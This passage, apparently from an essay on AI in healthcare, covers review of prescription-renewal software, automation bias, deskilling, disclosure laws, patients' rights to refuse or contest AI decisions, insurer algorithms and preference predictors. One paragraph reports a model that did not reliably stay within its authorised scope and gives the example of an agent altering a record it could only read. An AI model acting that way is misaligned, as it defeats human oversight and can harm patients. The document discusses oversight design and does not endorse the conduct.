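| Approval of every renewal by a doctor who mostly clicks through | 10% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Careful audit of a random 10% | 80% | 100 | 8 | 92 |

Even a careless approver prevents more errors than the auditor, who prevents none directly. But the careless approver makes the software look safer than it is. She reports ten errors in 4,000 renewals, or 0.25%, when the true rate is ten times higher. The auditor finds eight in 400, or 2%, which is close to the true rate. The approver's figures would badly mislead a regulator deciding whether the software could work unsupervised. Utah's agreement rates could mislead in the same way, because nobody knows how many errors there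 were for the physicians to find. A clinic could measure its reviewers' detection rate by slipping in some requests with known errors.

The audit also takes less time. At two minutes each, 4,000 approvals take about 133 hours, while 400 audits at ten minutes each take about 67.

However, audits are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose an update causes the software to mishandle one combination of drugs, which comes up in one renewal in a thousand, or four times a month. The auditor has an 8% chance of finding each case, so her chance of catching any in the first month is only about 28% (1 − 0.92⁴). After three months the chance is 63%, but by then the software has given twelve patients the wrong drugs. Looking for such cases deliberately would work far better than random sampling, and a clinic could do this if it knew about the update.

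### Automation bias

The detection rate matters most in this calculation, and it probably falls when the software is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation.

Much of the early medical evidence came from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced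 readers.

These falls overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion, because readers presumably also did better than usual on the mammograms where the suggestion was right. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, probably far more often than a hospital would accept. Doctors would not necessarily do better with more accurate software, because readers who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one.

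Later studies have tested AI advice on diagnosis more broadly. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), correct AI advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold in a simulation with 223 health professionals, though this must mean the odds unless fewer than one in ten participants were right unaided. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased.

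There is less randomised evidence, and most of it comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a more realistic randomised trial, in which an AI made suggestions while doctors questioned a simulated patient. It also found signs that doctors relied too much on the AI. Doctors can also rely on AI too little. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the language model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but giving doctors the model hardly raised their scores. The Kenyan clinical officers who dismissed valid alerts also relied on AI too little.

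None of these experiments observed a doctor approving hundreds of routine renewals, so they cannot supply the detection rate for Utah, but they do suggest where it will be lowest. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong advice. A reviewer is therefore likely to defer when the missing blood test is in another hospital's records, even though her checking would be most useful then. According to the review, showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

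### Deskilling

Automation bias affects doctors while an AI is advising them. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a system to do the task, which shows when the AI is off. The main medical evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

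Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

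A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether examinations had become more hurried. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist who appraised the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean.

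Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, a smaller share than before they began using it, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become so much worse at searching that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already deskilled. Either way, the harm to patients is uncertain, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

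A larger study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software, and measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
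|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, the software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly from before they used it to afterwards. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the fall in Poland, so the study is only weak evidence against deskilling.

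The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a hospital that uses AI every day, because it would need its doctors' unaided skill on the day the software failed.

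Other results are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although doctors may improve over that long for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, but the study included only six endoscopists.

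van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

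### The dilemma of review

A clinician's approval of the software's decisions may become a formality if those decisions are nearly always right. But if the hospital removes her from the process, it may have nobody able to step in when the software fails.

More accurate software makes the first problem worse. At an error rate of 2.5%, a doctor who approves 200 renewals a day will see about five errors daily. At 0.1%, she will see about one a working week, and to catch it she has to stay alert through a thousand requests.

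The evidence for the second problem is weaker, and how serious it is depends on the task. A doctor who stops approving renewals still prescribes, orders blood tests and treats side effects, so she will probably keep most of the knowledge she would need to take over. An endoscopist who left polyp detection entirely to software, however, would not practise it anywhere else. A clinic can also lose the ability to step in even if its doctors keep their skills. If it has closed its refill desk and the software fails, it may have no staff free to handle the requests.

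One reply is to divide cases between software and clinicians. Liu and Xu would give AI full authority over low-risk routine tasks, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave high-risk decisions to people. A clinic could also have the software refer low-confidence cases to a clinician. A physician who saw only the requests that Utah's software escalated would find about seven in ten worth a closer look, so she would have good reason to pay attention. But software cannot escalate an error it does not detect, so the clinic would still need to audit a sample of the requests the software approved.

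In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues develop this approach for agents that carry out long series of small actions. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and a later review of overall patterns may come too late to prevent harm. They propose that the person in charge set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then revise them after inspecting its logs.

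They also distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the immediate action, from distal ones such as plans and values. A renewal agent might respond perfectly to the facts that a patient's tablets are running out and the dose matches her last prescription, but miss that she and her doctor had planned to stop the drug by summer. Human colleagues often pick up such plans in conversation, but someone has to write them down for an agent in a form it can use. Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that this kind of oversight may give only an illusion of control. Control also depends on who writes the rules. If a hospital's managers and the vendor write them, the treating doctor has little control, however well the agent follows them.

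Another reply is to make the doctor record her own decision before she sees the AI's. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, say these techniques might help restore critical thinking. Recording her decision first keeps the AI from influencing the doctor's initial judgement, although she may still abandon a correct answer when she sees a wrong one. Doing this for every case would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A clinic could do it for a random 5% of cases, which would keep the doctor in practice and give a fairer measure of how often she and the AI disagree.

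van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. If the AI improves care, though, patients treated while it is off pay for keeping the doctors skilled. In Norway that cost would have been small for experienced endoscopists, who found no more polyps with the software than without it, but larger for the patients of inexperienced ones. Practising on recorded or simulated cases avoids the problem, provided the skill carries over to real patients.

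All these replies address a gradual loss of control, in which the software does only what its operator has allowed but people lose the ability or the habit of steering it. An agent can also exceed its authorised scope, for example by altering a record it had permission only to read. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An attentive reviewer offers little protection against this because the unauthorised action may never reach her queue, so a hospital also needs technical limits on what an agent can open, change and send.

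### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include AI medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale. The oversight safeguards must suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. They must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and they must be able to stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority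 and support.

According to Santangelo and colleagues, the Act's requirements for AI medical devices apply from August 2028. Until then, manufacturers and hospitals in the EU are still subject to the EU's existing rules on medical devices and data protection.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules for an agent in advance can count as oversight under the article. A monthly audit on its own would be harder to defend, because the auditor could not override a particular renewal before the patient took the tablets. A hospital might also claim to comply by having one doctor review 200 requests a day, with a stop button available. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, so compliance would depend on whether regulators and courts accept that the doctor can oversee the system "effectively" at that pace.

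## What patients must be told, and what they may refuse or contest

When software decides about their care, patients may have a claim to know that an AI made the decision, to have a human make it instead, and to challenge the result. A health system can honour one of these claims and ignore the others. Utah's Doctronic pilot tells patients at the start that they are dealing with AI and lets them ask for a physician at any point. If a hospital doesn't tell a patient that its triage program moved her down the queue, she may be entitled to object but has no reason to suspect it happened.

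### Is the use of AI material?

The usual argument for disclosure is that informed consent requires it. If the use of AI is material to a patient's decision, a doctor who doesn't mention it has not obtained valid consent. American states are split on whether to judge materiality from the standpoint of a reasonable physician or a reasonable patient, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. The patient standard favours disclosure more, since patients may care about something that doctors regard as routine.

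Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no general duty to disclose. He considers a proposal by Jessica Findley and colleagues that information is probably material if it would lead many patients to change their decisions, and makes four objections:

- A doctor's judgement already draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to list them. He takes this comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen.
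- Patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality.
- Experiments have found that people distrust algorithms they use themselves. They have not found that people distrust a doctor who uses one.
- Avoiding an algorithm that performs better than the alternative is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it.

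He also rejects the argument that patients need to know because AI is risky. He argues that if software is unreliable or biased, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it. Warning the patient instead shifts responsibility from the hospital to her and lets the hospital say it has done its duty. He adds that doctors also have biases and do not disclose them.

The second objection shows that a patient's preference alone is not enough to require disclosure. Unlike a doctor's sexuality, though, the source of a diagnosis has a bearing on the treatment. The fourth objection assumes that patients avoid AI only because they doubt its accuracy, but a patient might accept that the software is accurate and still want a doctor who knows her, or worry about where her data will go. Hatherley himself defended the opposite conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), at least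 for systems that recommend treatments, arguing that they threaten patients' autonomous choices.

Patients disagree about whether they need to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man told a focus group, "If a plumber comes to my house, I don't ask what tool he uses." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced his physician's opinion. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates generally favoured telling patients at the point of care, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add paperwork.

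Several writers make disclosure depend on what the AI does. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* would require a surgeon to disclose that AI estimated a patient's personal risk or ranked the options, but not that it corrected the grammar of a letter she had approved. This seems right for decision support, although hospitals may be too quick to classify their own tools as not needing disclosure. In a report for the Council of Europe, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt notes that many hospitals treat risk prediction as administrative, while some ask for explicit consent before using AI to identify patients likely to die within 48 hours.

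### When the AI decides

Hatherley limits his argument to decision support and relies on the fact that such a system "does not make decisions" and only gives the clinician information to consider. Much of the argument fails when software renews prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards, as Utah plans for Phase Two.

Cohen's comparison with a half-remembered lecture no longer applies when software can send a prescription to a pharmacy. The lack of evidence about patients' attitudes to doctors who use AI also stops mattering, because the patient is now relying on the software itself. The plumber comparison fails as well, because it assumes that a plumber comes to the house.

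Who decides is material information for a patient, even if the software is on average at least as accurate as a doctor, because knowing it can affect what she ought to do. Hatherley could still object that a reasonable patient has no cause to care in that case, but suppose a hospital told her last month to stop one of her tablets. If she thinks her doctor will read her request, she may assume that he knows about the change. If she knows that no clinician will see the request first, she has a reason to mention it. A well-designed system would ask about recent changes, but it cannot ask about everything a patient might wrongly assume is already known.

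A harder case is a doctor who approves 200 renewals a day, mostly by clicking through. Formally, the software only advises her. Hatherley would say the fault is the poor review rather than the failure to disclose it, and he would be right that the clinic should fix the review first. Until then, though, patients believe a doctor has considered their cases, and the clinic may know she has not. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that truthfulness can require disclosing the AI's role even when most people would not find it material, partly because a patient who does care may never think to ask.

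A useful notice would therefore describe the decision rather than the technology. A patient learns much more from "Software approved this renewal, and no clinician has seen it" than from "This clinic uses AI". Hatherley's warning about shifting responsibility still applies, since neither notice would excuse a clinic for using unsafe software.

### What current laws require

Few disclosure laws distinguish between an AI that advises and one that decides. California's AB 3030, enacted on 28 September 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 3030*, 2024), regulates messages. Clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts any communication that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). In August 2026 the California Board of Behavioral Sciences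 (2026) still listed the disclosure duty as existing law.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment from a patient's record. Practitioners must also review the records that AI creates, but this doesn't exempt them from disclosure. California does waive disclosure when a practitioner has reviewed the AI's work. That exception is generous, because a reviewer may pay little attention to software that is usually right.

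The other Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. As codified in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), it applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must notify the patient by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but the provider can give it through a hyperlink. Only the attorney general can sue, and only if the provider doesn't fix the violation within 60 days of being told about it.

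The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* reads HB 149 more narrowly, as covering care in which the patient "interacts with" an AI system. The statute gives some support to both readings, because the notice it requires says that the person is interacting with AI. The table applies the three American laws to four situations.

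| Must someone tell the patient? | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor gets a suggested diagnosis from AI and explains it herself | No | Yes | Yes on the statute's wording; no on the medical association's reading |
| Generative AI drafts a message about a test result and a nurse reviews it | No | Only if AI also helped with the diagnosis | Yes on the wording; probably no on the narrower reading |
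| A clinic's generative AI chatbot gives medical advice that nobody reviews | Yes | Unclear, because the duty falls on practitioners | Yes |
| Software questions a patient and renews her prescription without a clinician | Only if generative AI writes to her about clinical information | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably |

The last "probably" reflects a possible gap in HB 149, which defines health care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides. A company whose software acted alone could argue that it provides no such service, even though its patient would need a notice more than anyone else in the table.

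According to Santangelo and colleagues, the EU's AI Act has required since 2 August 2026 that patients be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Italy requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

### Asking for a human instead

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They argued that physicians help patients work out what they want, that AI can be biased and hard to understand, and that patients may have rational concerns about its effects on society. A patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis.

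Hatherley distinguishes between a weak right to refuse a diagnosis or plan that comes entirely from AI and a strong right to refuse any use of AI in one's care. He rejects the strong right because patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, yet nobody thinks they have a right to be treated outside it. Hospitals would also have to maintain duplicate equipment for anyone who objected to a scanner with built-in AI.

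The first of these points is only a minor objection to the weak version, which can rest on the patient's wish to have a person consider her case rather than on her views about society. Cost remains a problem, because "refusing AI" combines two claims. A patient who declines a prescription written by software is refusing an intervention, which a competent adult may do for any reason. A patient who wants a doctor to write the prescription instead is asking for someone's time. Similarly, a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, but that right does not entitle him to every alternative regardless of the effect on other patients.

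The time doctors spend on these requests can grow quickly. In a hypothetical clinic, software handles 1,000 renewals a month, and a doctor needs ten minutes to do one from scratch. If 2% of patients ask for a doctor, she spends a little over three hours a month on their requests. If 30% ask, she spends 50 hours, enough for 150 twenty-minute appointments. The clinic could hire another doctor or accept longer waits, either for the patients who refuse or for everyone. It could also charge for human review, but then only patients who could afford the fee could refuse.

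The human alternative may also be worse for the patient who chooses it. Someone with a suspicious mole might refuse an AI examination today and wait six months for a dermatologist while a cancer spreads. She may take that risk for herself if she understands it, so the clinic should tell her how long the wait is and how the delay could harm her. But she cannot accept the risk for people further down the waiting list. Santangelo and colleagues would respect a refusal where a clinically reasonable alternative is available without unjustified delay or inferior care. A clinic with enough doctors can offer one, but in a county with no specialist, a patient who refuses AI may get no care.

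This suggests a limited right. Where a clinic has doctors and patients can safely wait, it should offer a human decision and absorb the extra work from a modest number of requests. If requests began to displace other patients' care, it could require a better reason, such as a complicated history. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already provides a starting point by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* points out that the EU's AI Act contains no right to refuse automated medical decisions.

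### Challenging a result

A patient who accepts an AI decision may still think that it got her case wrong. Where the GDPR permits automated decisions, it generally lets people express their point of view and contest the result. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that this right is empty if all the patient can do is say that she disagrees. They list thirteen things that she should be able to find out, in four groups:

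- Data: what kinds of personal data the system used, and where they came from.
- Bias: what data the developers trained it on, who labelled those data, and what tests for bias the system has had.
- Performance: how accurate the system is, how its developers tested it, which facts about her led to the diagnosis, what the alternatives were, and what would cause someone to reconsider.
- Division of labour: what the AI did, what the health professionals did, and who is legally responsible.

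Patients need different information depending on what they want to challenge. Suppose software lowers a woman's dose of a blood thinner because a laboratory filed another patient's kidney result in her record. She needs to know that a kidney result led to the change, where that result came from, and that a new test could reverse the change. The system's accuracy across 10,000 patients would not help her challenge it. A man who suspects that a skin cancer program performs poorly on dark skin does need accuracy figures from many patients, broken down by skin colour.

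Ploug and Holm do not want clinics to give every patient all thirteen items. Most patients will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. But clinics must always tell patients when a professional has used AI advice, because otherwise patients would not know there was anything to contest. This argument for disclosure does not depend on whether AI is material to consent, and Hatherley's paper does not address it.

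Most of the burden of Ploug and Holm's proposal falls on developers, who must record the information, and on hospitals, which must train staff to explain it. Ploug and Holm deny that the proposal would make systems less accurate, because it does not require anyone to follow every step of the computation. They also argue that patients should be able to contest a doctor's diagnosis, although the information patients need will differ. This is their reply to the complaint that the proposal holds AI to a higher standard than doctors, who cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning either.

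A more serious objection is that a patient could have all thirteen items and still gain nothing by contesting the decision. Someone must be able to reopen it, and that person may defer to the software. The decision may also have done irreversible harm before she complains. Confident and well-educated patients are likely to use the right to contest most, so a clinic that relied on complaints to find errors would tend to miss those affecting other patients.

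Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, propose a right to a second opinion that need not come from a physician. If another AI system could supply the opinion, it would cost less. But a system trained on similar data might repeat the first one's mistake, and any system would repeat a mistake caused by a misfiled kidney result if it received the same result.

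### The values inside a ranking

An AI system's recommendation can be wrong for a patient even when every fact behind it is right. Rosalind McDougall makes this argument in *Computer knows best* (2019) about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Any such ranking requires a judgement about what makes one treatment better than another, and Watson's gave priority to extending life. Patients differ about how much extra life is worth when the treatment makes them ill, so that judgement should have been theirs. McDougall fears that if nobody can see or change such value judgements, medicine will return to the old paternalism in which the doctor knew best, with a computer in the doctor's place.

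Two invented patients, Ruth and Daniel, have the same cancer and the same two options. The harsh treatment gives an average of 30 more months, 12 of them spent too ill to leave the house. The mild treatment gives 22 months, 2 of them spent that ill. Let *w* be the value a patient puts on a month of illness compared with a good month. The harsh treatment is then worth 18 + 12*w* good months and the mild one 20 + 2*w*.

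| | Value of an ill month (*w*) | Harsh treatment | Mild treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by survival alone | 1 | 30 | 22 | Harsh |
| Ruth, who hopes to meet her first grandchild | 0.8 | 27.6 | 21.6 | Harsh |
| Daniel, who sees no point in months he cannot spend outdoors | 0 | 18 | 20 | Mild |

Ranking treatments by survival suits Ruth but not Daniel. Using an average patient's values would not help Daniel either, because the harsh treatment ranks first whenever *w* is above 0.2. The system has to let *w* vary from patient to patient, which is what McDougall means when she calls for "value-flexible" AI.

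Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too. Strict control of blood sugar carries a greater risk of dangerous lows, whether a textbook recommends it or an insulin-dosing program targets it. He thinks patients' autonomy is under little threat if the doctor knows which values the system contains and discusses the options with the patient. This is a good reply for decision support, provided the doctor does know. It fails if software chooses Daniel's treatment, because no doctor is there to notice that the ranking does not suit him. An agent with authority to decide would first have to learn his priorities, as a clinician learns a patient's when they set a glucose target for her pump.

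Conversational systems might do this better than a doctor who has only ten minutes. A chatbot can ask Daniel what he wants from the time he has left, explain each option in terms of his answer, and go over the options again in the evening if he thinks of another question. McDougall herself, writing before language models could hold such a conversation, saw that AI offered opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks.

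The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is encouraging but indirect. Patients in Boston rated Google's AMIE highly for listening, but this does not establish that it identified what mattered to them, and few people with urgent care appointments would have faced a choice like Daniel's. People who leave out important symptoms, as in the British chatbot experiment, may be no better at volunteering their values, particularly if they have never had to compare months of life with months of illness. How a system asks the question could also influence the answer. A convincing trial would randomly assign patients with a real choice of treatments to discuss it with a doctor alone or with both a doctor and a chatbot, then check whether their treatment matched their priorities and whether they later regretted it.

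### Coverage decisions

Patients have the least control over AI that their insurer uses. Before paying for a treatment, an American health plan may decide whether the treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. The insurer's software may classify a treatment as unnecessary even though the doctor and patient have agreed on it. The patient did not choose the software, may not know that it exists, and often cannot afford the treatment without coverage.

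An insurer saves money when it refuses coverage. Ploug and Holm suggest that decision-makers with conflicting interests could reasonably face stricter requirements to make their decisions contestable, and they contrast medicine, where decisions must serve the patient, with finance. Coverage decisions concern medical care but involve the conflict of interest that Ploug and Holm associate with finance, so the case for notice, human review and appeal is at least as strong as it is in the clinic.

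Texas has gone furthest on human review. Its SB 815, passed in 2025, forbids insurers and their agents from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A qualified human must make any finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and the state's insurance department may audit how plans use AI. The prohibition covers only refusals, which makes sense because a mistaken refusal may deprive a patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. California enacted a law on AI in coverage decisions, SB 1120, on the same day as AB 3030.

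A human signature may not show that anyone reviewed the claim carefully, however. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that a program had marked for denial. Cigna disputed this account. If a reviewer worked that fast, a Texas court would have to decide whether the software had "partly" made the determination. The word seems broad enough to cover such a case, but the patient would first have to find out how the insurer reached its decision.

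In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies that oppose using autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). The association wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind each refusal. It also wants audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the guidelines change significantly. The policies don't bind insurers, and the association represents physicians, so it has an interest in keeping them in the process. The disclosures would still be useful to patients, since they include much of what Ploug and Holm think a person needs to contest a decision.

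Patients have also sued. In a class action filed in Minnesota in 2023, families of deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare plans alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue, because the plan's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. An insurer could therefore avoid similar claims by rewriting its documents to mention AI. Lawsuits can also take years, so patients who need nursing care immediately still need a quick way to appeal.

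## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

A patient who has lost consciousness cannot ask for a human decision-maker or contest a result. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, who survives a cardiac arrest with a severe brain injury. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue the nutrition or let her die. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

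Earp and his co-authors propose training a language model on an incapacitated patient's own writings and records to predict what the patient would choose. Choices about life support have almost none of the features that make a decision suitable for delegation, so they are the hardest case for letting software decide. But a prediction might also help the people who are deciding.

### How often relatives are right

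Substituted judgment means deciding for a patient who cannot decide by asking what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a question, what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, and a moral claim, that others ought to do what she would have decided. If nobody can answer the question, the decision is usually based on the patient's best interests instead. That may not help when the decision is whether to keep her alive, because whether continued life in her condition is good for her may depend on her values.

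The person who decides for the patient, called a surrogate, is usually a relative. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of surrogates' accuracy. The review covered 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several other studies found that physicians did worse.

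The review also found that discussing preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase.

Surrogates can have a high accuracy rate and still be poor judges of what patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug for stroke, and the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

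Relatives may also substitute their own values for the patient's. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations.

### Two kinds of predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule as an alternative. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates did so in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers left out.

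Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, planned a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. A representative survey of 110 to 130 questions would record people's age, education, religion, health and experience of illness. It would also ask whether they would want treatment in various situations, specifying how burdensome the treatment was and how likely and long-lasting each outcome was. A statistical model would use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would choose. Rid and Wendler intended doctors and relatives to consult the predictor together when both the patient's wishes and her best interests were unclear.

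A model that predicts a patient's choices from her age and background will tend to be wrong about people who differ from others in their group. The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose would use evidence about the individual, such as emails, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on this material so that its output reflects the new text. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much she would want her family involved.

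Predictions from a language model trained on a patient's own writing could be wrong or misleading. People present a selective picture of themselves online. If a patient has left little text, the model may reproduce views common in its original training data instead. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's answer, and its answers may be worded just as confidently when it has almost no evidence as when it has good evidence.

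### The argument from accuracy

The case for following a predictor rather than a relative goes like this:

1. When a patient cannot decide, respecting her autonomy means giving her the treatment she would have chosen.
2. A predictor identifies that treatment more often than a relative does.
3. So following the predictor respects her autonomy better than following the relative.

The second premise is not yet established. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning prototype from the survey answers of 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its mean accuracy reached 70.6%, which they described as on par with or better than typical estimates for surrogates. Those estimates come from other studies that asked different questions, and in the 2007 comparison the choice of scenarios alone changed surrogates' scores by ten points,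 so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that the prototype is more accurate.

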